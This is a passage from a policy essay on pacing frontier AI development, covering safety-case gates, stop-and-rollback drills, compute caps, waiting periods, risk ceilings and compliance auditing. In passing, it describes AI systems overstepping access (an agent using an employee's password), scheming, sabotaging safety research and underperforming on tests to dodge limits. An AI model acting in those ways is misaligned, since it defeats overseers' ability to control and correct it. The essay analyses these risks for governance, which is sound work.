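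**Stopping and rolling back.** OpenAI argues that companies should pair tests with limited deployment and the ability to pause or roll back. It has withdrawn internal access to a model, which shows that a company can stop one once somebody decides to. In July the delay came before that decision, because OpenAI's staff noticed the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over. A drill could test the whole sequence. A separate team would run a harmless agent that behaved like a rogue one, without warning the people on duty, and time how long they took to notice it, end every copy, cancel its passwords and restore the last trusted version of the software. Before a model works on its successor, the drill should also include finding and removing everything the model had contributed.

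**Security of the weights.** Anthropic's report has sections on weight security and on isolating models during training, and the company's decision to delay a run suggests it was not satisfied with its protections for the next model. A failed attempt to defeat the protections is more convincing evidence than a description of them. The requirement proposed here is therefore that an outside team, with the skills and resources of the attackers the company expects, tries to steal the weights in a mock theft and fails.

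**Forecasts checked against results.** A developer must be able to predict its next model's abilities to know whether it could contain them. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, equivalent to about a month of progress. On a test of whether it could stand in for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A forecast based on the general index would have been much too low for research ability, which is what matters at the successor gate.

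Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Mythos Preview had sections on extrapolating to future models and on observations that could change its assessment, but together they filled only about a page. The August assessment of misalignment covers only models that already existed. A planning gate needs more than these reports provide. Before training, the developer would write down a predicted 90% range for each dangerous ability, and afterwards it would publish how often the results fell within those ranges. If only six in ten did, the next ranges would have to be much wider.

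Outside reviewers have worked under very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They had only the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned the February report, Anthropic supplied more material: its internal review, some monitoring results and details of a staff survey.

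The reviewers still came at the company's invitation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports but has not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An audit would be useful when a company changes its own thresholds. Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic's models might well have met the old threshold, since the company says they may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new one.

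The table separates what named proposals or companies ask for from the constructed additions.

| Evidence | Existing basis | Constructed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment audit | Amodei's risk assessments | Auditors must catch deliberately misaligned models |
| Incident record | Amodei's disclosure requirement | Outsiders repeat the search |
| Monitoring coverage | Amodei's risk assessments | No gaps for agents with sensitive permissions |
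| Stopping and rolling back | OpenAI's advice on deployment | Timed drills without warning |
| Security of the weights | Amodei's risk assessments | Mock theft by an outside team |
| Forecasts | Anthropic's section on future models | Ranges fixed before training and scored afterwards |
| Outside review | Amodei's testing and auditing | A verdict before the activity starts |

### A mixed result at the successor gate

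In August, Anthropic judged that its summer models had not reached its threshold for risky AI-assisted research, but with less confidence than before. The threshold is progress twice as fast as before AI began to speed it up, SiliconANGLE reports. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products, and the clearest tests had saturated, with scores too high to show further gains.

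An outside review can serve as a gate only if it arrives before the activity starts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In the table of gates, that finding calls for further testing while an older model assists research. But the review appeared on 5 November and concerned the models of 15 July, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in between. The models had also been assisting research all along, so switching to an older one would have meant taking them off projects, which is far more disruptive than waiting to put them on.

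Suppose the developer in the running example wants its new model to work on a successor. The developer starts with a 5% probability that the model is uncontrollable and a break-even probability of 1%. The model passes the 90% test, which lowers the 5% to 0.58%, and the stop drill succeeds, so the decision so far is "go".

The developer then finds in its records of internal use that one agent used an employee's password to finish a task. It judges this to be twice as likely from an uncontrollable model as from a controllable one, so the odds double and the probability rises to 1.16%. Monitors cover 90% of the agents with sensitive permissions. Of two outside reviewers, one thinks the model would speed up research by 50% and the other thinks it would double the pace, which is the company's limit.

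None of these results clearly justifies a stop, but the developer has not met every condition for "go", so it lets the older model continue to assist with research, sets a review date four weeks away and decides what to find out by then. The obvious first step is a second audit. If its mistakes are independent of the first audit's and the model passes, the probability falls to 0.13%. If the model recognises both audits, a second pass leaves the probability at 1.16%. If the second audit flags the model, the probability rises to about 9.5% and the developer stops.

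The developer could also narrow the request. If the new model may only write small pieces of code that people check line by line, the possible loss might fall from 99 to 49. The break-even probability would then be 2%, and the developer could accept a 1.16% risk for that use once monitors covered the agents writing the code.

The reviewers should handle their disagreement separately from the question of control, because even a controllable model could produce research faster than people can check it. They should agree in advance on a measurement, such as how long comparable projects take with each model. If they still disagree when the review date arrives, the older model stays in place.

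### Amodei's principles and the bills in Congress

Amodei proposed five principles in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing the frontier. In the text Lifland quotes, the risk assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security. Government agencies or organisations they license would have to test the models, and companies would have to publicly disclose serious incidents.

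This scheme is closer to the five gates than one that begins at release, because its assessments begin before training. The government could use its blocking power against "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. But the quoted principle gives no figure for an unacceptable risk. It also seems to leave the default at "continue", so a model with ambiguous results would go ahead unless officials acted.

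Lifland supports the blocking power but doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He thinks government decisions would have many problems but would still be better than trusting companies to weigh public risks against their own benefits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) questions Amodei's confidence that careful work can make the risks very small. If careful work is not enough, a company could pass a thorough inspection of its procedures and still have an uncontrollable model.

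Three proposals in the US Congress would also give the government power to block dangerous models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up evaluations and create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none had become law by 4 December. They differ in what happens before the government steps in:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could block a model, but a developer would not know in advance which results were good enough.
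- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. At that gate, the default is "no" until the regulator says "yes". A company that kept its best model for internal use, as Anthropic did with Model 2, would not need that approval.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for several generations of models.

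An earlier draft bill from Anthropic shows how much the burden of proof matters. Under that draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Evidence in the middle zone could not meet that standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the draft a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it was clearly better than no bill, given how many state laws it would have overridden.

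Amodei's November position is stronger. He wants a federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed, and he would not let compliance protect a company from liability. Remaining liable gives a developer a reason to act on a warning that the official tests do not cover.

### Altman and Brockman's capability thresholds

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think we must keep building smarter AI, but they want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards.

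For a common scale, they suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *P*(*wᵢ*) is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th word of a text with *N* words, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *P*(*wᵢ*)]

A model that gives every correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

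Perplexity is useful for the training and planning gates because it takes little compute to measure, developers can follow it during pretraining, and companies can compare scores if they use the same text and none has trained on it. However, it measures only prediction. Companies add many abilities after pretraining by rewarding success at tasks, and these may barely affect how well a model predicts ordinary text. Model 2's unexpected skill at research shows the risk of relying on any single general score. Perplexity also provides no evidence about whether a model is controllable, so it can help decide when a developer must produce a safety case but not whether the case is good.

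Altman and Brockman would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a better measure for a gate, and a developer could test it by planting known violations in agents' records and counting how many the monitors catch. But Constantin notes that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the essay as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". This is slightly unfair, because the essay does put the burden of proof on developers. But without a specific number and someone to judge the proof, OpenAI could accept the essay's principles and still train any model it wanted.

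### The objection that safety cases stop development too late

Most of these proposals eventually depend on someone arguing that a model is safe enough. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises schemes in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it can't convince them. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may work less well than expected.

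The comparison can be put in numbers. Let *C* be the level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous, *v* the speed at which capability rises, *t* the time between a test and an effective halt, and *e* the possible error in the forecast. The trigger should then be no higher than

*C* − *vt* − *e*

In a hypothetical case, danger begins at 100 on some index, capability rises by 2 points a month, a review and halt take four months, and forecasts can be wrong by 5 points. The trigger should then be no higher than 87. If AI-assisted research doubled the monthly rise, the trigger should be no higher than 79. Nobody knows *C* for a real model, which is a strong reason to leave a wide margin.

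Westover's objection also applies to developments that don't involve deployment. Someone could steal a company's methods and use them to build a dangerous model, even if the company had not built one. Rivals would find a promise to stop later hard to believe, and the stop might come too suddenly to arrange an international agreement. Companies also have a reason to avoid revealing tests, such as hacking exercises, if they expect a bad result to halt their work.

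Gates before training and before planning the next increase partly address this, because they make security a condition of proceeding and can stop development well before deployment. Mandatory tests, which Amodei proposes, would limit a company's freedom to skip tests that might go badly, and a gate can treat a missing result as a reason not to proceed. But the early gates depend on forecasts about a model that nobody has built, so they leave more margin for safety but rely on worse information about where the danger begins. They also give rivals no evidence that a company is serious about stopping, since a company that passes every gate never has to slow down.

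### The objection that nobody can make a convincing case

Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to judge long, confusing arguments without a principled method. Under strong pressure to continue, they would probably approve dangerous models, and companies would carry on as before. Loose standards could also let regulators favour one company over another.

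Westover also worries, though less strongly, that such a scheme might pause development for too long, which could let an adversary build powerful AI first. If nobody can make a convincing safety case, auditors who apply the standard honestly will reject every sufficiently capable model, which amounts to a ban with no clear end, while auditors who give in to pressure won't stop any model. The outcome depends more on who appoints the auditors and what the rule requires when they are unsure than on the quality of the safety cases.

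An earlier estimate was that a company that built AI that outperformed the best human experts within four years would have less than a 20% chance of making a high-assurance safety case. Such a case might have to show that the company's work had less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime. The estimate was based on the argument that the company would need security strong enough to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states, and that no company was likely to achieve this in that time without severely reducing its own productivity.

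The company would also have to rule out scheming, in which its AI hides aims of its own and acts on them. Unusually favourable evidence, which had about a 15% chance of turning up, might lower the probability of scheming to 3%. Reaching 0.25% would take further evidence or safeguards that cut the risk by a factor of about 12.

Earlier AI systems could help with the safety research. On optimistic assumptions, the company might have AI that tripled the rate of research for one year and multiplied it by ten for another. If delays halved the benefit, the gain would be about six extra years' worth of research. About five of those years would come from the more powerful systems, and the company would first need a safety case showing that those systems would not sabotage the work.

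One reply is that the required level of assurance is a choice, and 0.25% is stricter than the 1% in the running example. Those who made the argument accepted that a case for a 5% risk would be more feasible, though they expected security to remain an obstacle. Another reply is that a case for one restricted use of one model is easier to make than a case for everything a company will ever do. A developer that cannot show that a model is safe to release may still be able to show that ten people can safely study it in a sealed laboratory.

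The forecast also assumed that no company would pause for years on its own and that strong government action was unlikely in the near term. By December 2026, members of Congress had drafted bills that would grant blocking powers, which makes the second assumption less secure, although none of the bills has passed.

The argument's practical advice still holds despite these replies. If development will go ahead whatever the result, a company gains little from tests that can only support a safety case. Tests are more useful if they could produce evidence of danger clear enough to change someone's decision. By that standard, "Stop" is the most valuable column in the table of gates, and a company has a gate only if it can name a result that would go in that column.

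Westover wants governments to use risk assessment as one input to a broader judgement about how fast AI should advance. But Westover thinks the Hugging Face incident and recent security failures at AI companies already show that development at full speed is unsafe. Westover would therefore start with limits that apply to every model regardless of its test results, such as a six-month delay before a new model may assist AI research, and develop a science of risk assessment while those limits are in force.

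## Limits on pace: risk ceilings, speed limits, waiting periods and compute caps

A limit on pace slows AI development without stopping it. Whether this makes development safer depends on where the danger comes from. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) defines the hazard as the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in dividing it into two kinds. State hazard comes from having a model in use, since every month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

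Slowing down alone does not reduce step hazard, because the developer still takes the same steps. It also increases total state hazard, because the developer spends longer with each model. Suppose that each month with a model in use adds 0.02 to the total hazard, and that the steps to some final level of capability add 0.5 however long they take. Over 18 months, the total is 18 × 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.86. A total hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so the risk is 58%. Spreading the same steps over 36 months raises the total to 1.22 and the risk to 70%.

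The extra time helps only if someone uses it to make models safer. The table adds the assumption that safety research steadily lowers both kinds of hazard.

| Fall in hazard from safety research | Risk over 18 months | Risk over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 70% |
| About 5% a month | 43% | 43% |
| About 10% a month | 33% | 28% |

With these figures, slowing down is worthwhile only if safety research lowers the hazard by more than about 5% a month, and nobody has measured the real rate.

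### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator can keep two promises that appear in proposals for pacing AI. One is a risk ceiling, which caps the hazard in any month. The other is a deadline, which lets each level of capability arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, to reduce the risk that a rival takes the lead. The regulator must make both promises before knowing how productive safety research will be.

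The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 in between, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company's computing power, or compute, doubles every six months. Half of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. The hazard is

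[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × e^(−*S*)

where *h*(*F*) is the state hazard of a model with capability *F*, *k*(*F*) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, *v* is the speed at which capability rises and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. During a pause *v* is zero, so step hazard disappears but state hazard continues.

Safety knowledge is a stock because what researchers learn now keeps protecting every later model. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to *S* halves the hazard. In Gan's main scenario, a month of research with the usual 5% of compute cuts all later hazard by 8.3%. Even so, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

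Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The minimum time needed to comply follows in three steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Reducing the hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If all compute went to safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months. Before rounding, that makes 17.2 months in total.

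In the third step, safety research gets 20 times its usual compute but produces knowledge only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns. The halvings take 17.2 months, which is within the 30 months the deadline allows (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay). If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and no schedule could satisfy both promises.

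The minimum time is less sensitive to how dangerous the final model is. With the same ceiling, it would rise to about 27 months if the model's hazard were ten times as high and fall to about 7 months if the hazard were a tenth as high. A regulator therefore has more to gain from measuring what safety research achieves than from refining its estimate of the hazard.

A monthly ceiling can also allow a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. In practice the hazard would be well below the ceiling for most of that time, but a regulator concerned with total risk should also cap it directly.

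### Learn, then replay

A policy called "learn, then replay" can keep both promises. For 12 months, the company uses all its compute for safety research and does not advance its models. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Because compute has quadrupled by then, capability research that would have taken half the company's compute a year earlier now takes an eighth, and the other seven eighths go to safety research.

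This policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. The risk of catastrophe is 8% at that threshold and 2% if research is as productive as assumed, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Below 57% of the assumed productivity, no policy can meet both commitments. Between 57% and 69%, it is unknown whether any policy can.

Customers receive nothing for 30 months. Gan puts this loss at 13% of the value of five years of service, but a company that depends on sales could hardly survive it without outside money. If a regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, the loss could be smaller. The company would learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39% of its compute during the replay. Customers would lose 4.1% of five years of service, and the risk would be 8%.

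All these figures come from judgements, not measurements. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives the 75% "for the sake of example". The same example includes the 18 months and a guess that a well-run cap on risk could reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan got the rate of 8.3% a month by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would produce that reduction. The equal split between state and step hazard is also an assumption. The 8% risk therefore follows from one group's guesses, and quoting it as a forecast would be a mistake.

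Gan also repeated the calculations with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, lowering the ceiling in proportion each time. The productivity that each policy needs did not change, but these calculations don't test whether it would change if the ceiling stayed fixed.

The policy also relies on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of it lost its value by the time the final model arrived, "learn, then replay" would fail even at the assumed productivity. Amodei's complaint that researchers learned little about later models from studying 2023 models suggests this could happen, although a model that can automate software engineering is a much better subject for research than GPT-4 was.

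### Pausing early or late

A company that can afford only one long pause has to decide when to take it. Let *m* be the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* the total hazard still to come and *w* the monthly hazard of keeping the present model in use. If the company afterwards resumes the same path, a short pause lowers the total risk when

*m* × *A* > *w*

At the start of Gan's scenario, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.119 of hazard and adds 0.002. By month 16, pausing no longer helps, because the current model is already dangerous and, with little development remaining, there is little hazard left for new knowledge to reduce.

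Waiting can still be right if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if early knowledge goes out of date. Gan tested both possibilities with a 12-month pause that moves compute from capability research to safety research.

| Productivity of research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
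|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Starting a pause late is clearly better only if research becomes more productive over time and knowledge gained early loses value. Both are plausible, and Bostrom and Amodei expect roughly this. Even then, choosing the best time to pause lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than pausing immediately, while pausing at all lowers it by at least 45 points. These figures give little reason to delay a pause to get the timing right.

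A risk ceiling can also force a company to pause at a worse time. With the assumptions in the last row and a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then, 12 months of research does not produce enough knowledge to protect the final models, and after that the company has already broken the ceiling. The best permitted start leaves a risk of about 32%, compared with 27% without the ceiling.

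Compute keeps growing during a pause, which complicates the choice. In Gan's scenario, an early 12-month pause lowers the risk by almost five points even if researchers learn nothing, because the company resumes with more compute and spends less time at each dangerous level. This result assumes that the hazard of each step depends only on how far capability rises. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the faster catch-up could cancel the benefit.

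Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes an extreme case of rushed catch-up, in which a US–China deal halts software progress from about 2030 while total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes AI-driven progress about five times faster, so if the deal collapsed in 2033, changes that would have taken a year could take about two weeks. A long pause should therefore also limit the growth of compute, or keep most of it committed to other uses.

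### Taking compute from customers or from research

Safety research can also grow without any slowdown if customers give up the compute. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan compares this with taking the compute from capability research. When customers give it up, they receive less service, but every new capability arrives on time. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new model, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will no longer need once development is complete.

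In the main scenario, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service during the 18 months. Spending the extra safety compute early lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, or to 14% if the risk at full speed is only 25%. Slowing capability research as well would lower either figure by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the benefit at this budget comes from the safety research. The remaining 51% is still far above the 8% of "learn, then replay", which requires a much larger sacrifice from customers.

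The answer changes if capability research already uses more than about 64% of the compute, because cutting it then causes less delay. According to Gan, at least 73% of the compute spending in one frontier company's 2026 accounts was for purposes other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, taking compute from capability research would cause the smaller delay.

### Adaptive speed limits

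The policies described so far follow a schedule fixed in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo instead propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale a technology in each period. The cap changes as evidence arrives, either from waiting or from using the technology.

Besides treating every increase in scale as irreversible, their model makes three main assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad, and a bad one does more harm the further a company scales it.
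- Compared with society, the company gives more weight to the gains or less weight to the harm.
- The company knows at least as much as the regulator.

Suppose a technology at full scale would bring society 1 unit of benefit a year if it is good and 6 units of harm a year if it is bad, with a 10% chance that it is bad. Everyone will know which it is in a year. Going to full scale now has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 a year, or 0.6 over two years. Waiting gives nothing in the first year and an expected 0.9 in the second, because the regulator would then allow the technology only if it is good. The best cap is therefore zero for the first year, then full scale if the technology is good and zero if it is bad. A company that bore only half of the harm would expect 0.6 a year from going ahead, or 1.2 over two years. That is more than the 0.9 from waiting, so it would not wait without the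 cap.

In the first of their two theorems, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule, including a tax, gives society a better worst-case result than a cap, across everything the company might know or want. To find the cap, the regulator works out how it would scale the technology if it were in direct control. A company that stays below the cap must have a reason for caution, and because the company worries less about harm than society does, that reason is good enough for society too.

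The second theorem shows that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both has this guarantee and would never give the regulator reason to replace it later. This is attractive because developers have rewritten their own triggers just as a model was about to meet them. But the theorem assumes that the regulator always acts for society, so it offers no protection against one that gives in to pressure.

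The guarantee holds even if the regulator is ignorant about the company, but it also requires the regulator to know a great deal about AI. To set the cap, the regulator needs the probability that the technology is harmful, the benefit and harm at every level, and the chance of each possible piece of evidence appearing at each level and date. In the example, a regulator that thought the harm was 3 instead of 6 would allow full scale at once, and the theorem offers no protection against that mistake. In effect, the regulator has to estimate *p*, *D* and *L* for every future model, along with the quality of every future test. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how anyone would enforce them.

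Their model also treats danger differently from Gan's. Harm depends on the level the technology has reached and how long it stays there, which resembles state hazard, and individual steps add no hazard of their own. The model also has no point at which the danger ends. Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends once the final AI model arrives with people still in control, which makes it harmful to linger just short of that point. Anyone who doubts that the danger would end there has a stronger reason to go slowly.

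### What people mean by pacing

The policy writer Anton Leicht has criticised pacing for lacking an agreed meaning, and its supporters do define it differently. Amodei wants capabilities to advance slowly enough for "risk prevention" to keep up. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as delaying when AI reaches a particular level of capability. Dean Ball, who signed the July statement, means a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's", as quoted by thezvi. Under Ball's definition, a company could be pacing even if it improved its models faster next year than this year.

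A promise to limit the pace of AI scaling therefore means little until it specifies a quantity and a numerical limit on it. Each rule below sets such a limit on a different quantity.

### Modelled delays from four practical rules

In November, Amodei proposed a waiting period before a much more capable new model is allowed to help improve later ones. The period would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

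Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of compute that a company may use for capability research. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. Under a 15% cap, most of the freed compute would go to serving customers and to safety research.

Lifland reports how far the AI Futures Project expects the waiting periods and the training delay to push back two milestones. Larsen and Dean give a rough figure for the cap.

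| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate figure |
| 15% cap on capability research | About a year, for the rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research | No separate figure |

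The figures for the waits and the training delay are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. The figures for the 60–90 day wait also assume the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Since Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", the real delay would probably be shorter. Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

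In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model separately and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The close agreement between the two sets of results is a check on the arithmetic but not on the model, because both depend on the same one. In Gan's model, however, research has to be done with models 21 months old to produce a 12-month delay, so the delay is shorter than the lag instead of longer.

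Gould and Bostock explain that a wait achieves so little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. A company that postpones a pretraining run can also continue the research that will improve that run. On these estimates, even a 90-day wait would provide less than half a year of extra time, not the year or two that Amodei hoped for, so an agency would have to make the wait much longer.

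Besides adding delay, a waiting period gives auditors time to examine a model before it can sabotage research or influence the training of its successor. Fourteen days is very short for this, and even 90 may not be enough. METR's latest review of Anthropic's research models appeared 113 days after the date it applied to.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that compute caps are about as good as, or slightly better than, rules requiring companies to use older models for research. Caps slow development immediately, while the rules on older models bring more long-term benefits, so the two would work best together. Larsen and Dean do not think the year gained from a 15% cap would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use that time to set up a more durable policy.

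*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that caps would slow progress even that much. Barnett estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The results suggested that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. However, people did most of the thinking behind those improvements. Once AI does the research, that thinking will use compute too, so a cap that counts it would restrict research much more.

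### Fixing the date or fixing the risk

A ceiling on hazard keeps the risk fixed and lets the date vary, so the company has to wait longer if safety research goes badly. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

A compute cap or waiting period, by contrast, slows development by much the same amount however well safety research goes, so a regulator can predict the delay but not the risk. If the research achieves nothing, the slowdown can increase the risk by prolonging state hazard. Gan finds that, in that case, strict limits on compute for capability research would raise the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and a 21-month lag on research models would raise it by about 17.

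The difference between 5 and 17 points comes from when each rule slows development. A lag has its greatest effect late, when models are improving fastest and are most dangerous to use. A fixed share of compute adds most of its time earlier, when models are less capable. The AI Futures Project considers this a weakness of compute limits, because time gained late is more valuable if advanced models can help with safety research. Gan's results favour time gained early in most cases. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, the compute limits always lowered the risk, by 15 to 71 points, while the lag's effect ranged from a 36-point reduction to a 12-point increase. Until someone shows that safety research is much more productive late, shifting compute to it early is the more reliable choice.

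| Rule | What it fixes | What it lets vary | What an outsider must verify | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ceiling | Hazard per month | Date | The hazard itself | Press assessors for a low estimate |
| Adaptive speed limit | Highest capability allowed on current evidence | Date and risk | The capability of every model, including internal ones | Make a model underperform in tests |
| Waiting period, 14 or 60–90 days | Time before a model may assist research | Risk | Which model each research task uses | Describe each improvement as insignificant |
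| 15% compute cap | Share of compute for capability research | Risk | What all the compute is for | Label capability research as safety research |
| Delayed training run | Earliest start of one run | Risk | That the run has not begun | Prepare a larger or more efficient run |

### Checking that companies comply

A risk ceiling is the hardest rule to check, because assessors would have to estimate a hazard that nobody can observe. The AI Futures Project suggests averaging the estimates of several outside assessors with employee-level access, and gives an example limit of 1% a month per company. It admits that companies would pressure the assessors, and warns that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute limit applies equally to every company.

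A 60-day waiting period is much simpler to measure, but a company could break it by doing the prohibited research on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland argues that almost every limit on AI research has this weakness, even if the rule never mentions compute, and that companies should therefore start by accounting for all their compute.

The full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the accounting could work. A company would log every job run on its chips, including who ran it, which chips it used and how long it ran. AI systems and staff would then decide which jobs contributed to capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research. An outside auditor would check the report.

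A company determined to cheat could evade the basic version of this scheme. Dean and Larsen believe that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might really be using 21%. A regulator that wanted a true limit of 15% would therefore have to set the cap at 9%.

The hardest judgement is whether a project counts as safety research or capability research, since many projects are both. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would avoid most disputes over this by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their compulsory safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would pay for all of it and have to share the results with its competitors. But the company might keep its best methods out of the safety experiments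 to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to its strongest models.

A company could also get round a compute cap by buying training data that another firm had generated with AI, or by training on records of its customers' conversations, because the compute used to produce them counts as customer service. The AI Futures Project would prohibit both. During a full halt to training, a company could still prepare data and improve its software, so progress might jump when the halt ended. Auditors who looked only at training runs would miss this preparation.

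## Rivals, incentives and whether a pause rule will be kept

A developer with no rivals can assume that pausing prevents the harm from an uncontrollable model. If a rival is working on a similar model, the developer may pause, lose its lead and suffer the same catastrophe anyway. Whether its pause rule makes sense then depends on what the rival does, which depends on whether the rival believes the developer will keep the rule.

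### A pause with two developers

In the running example (*p* = 5%, *D* = 1, *L* = 99), suppose developer A has a rival, B, that faces the same choice. Their models are so alike that either both are controllable or neither is, and a catastrophe harms both developers equally. If the models are controllable and only one developer continues, that developer gains a lead worth 5 units, and the other loses 5 units plus the usual 1 from a false pause.

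A can pause regardless of what B does, race regardless of what B does, or pause only as long as B pauses too. The table shows A's expected loss.

| A's policy | B pauses unconditionally | B pauses if A does | B races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause unconditionally | 0.95 | 0.95 | 10.65 |
| Pause if B does | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.95 |
| Race | 0.20 | 4.95 | 4.95 |

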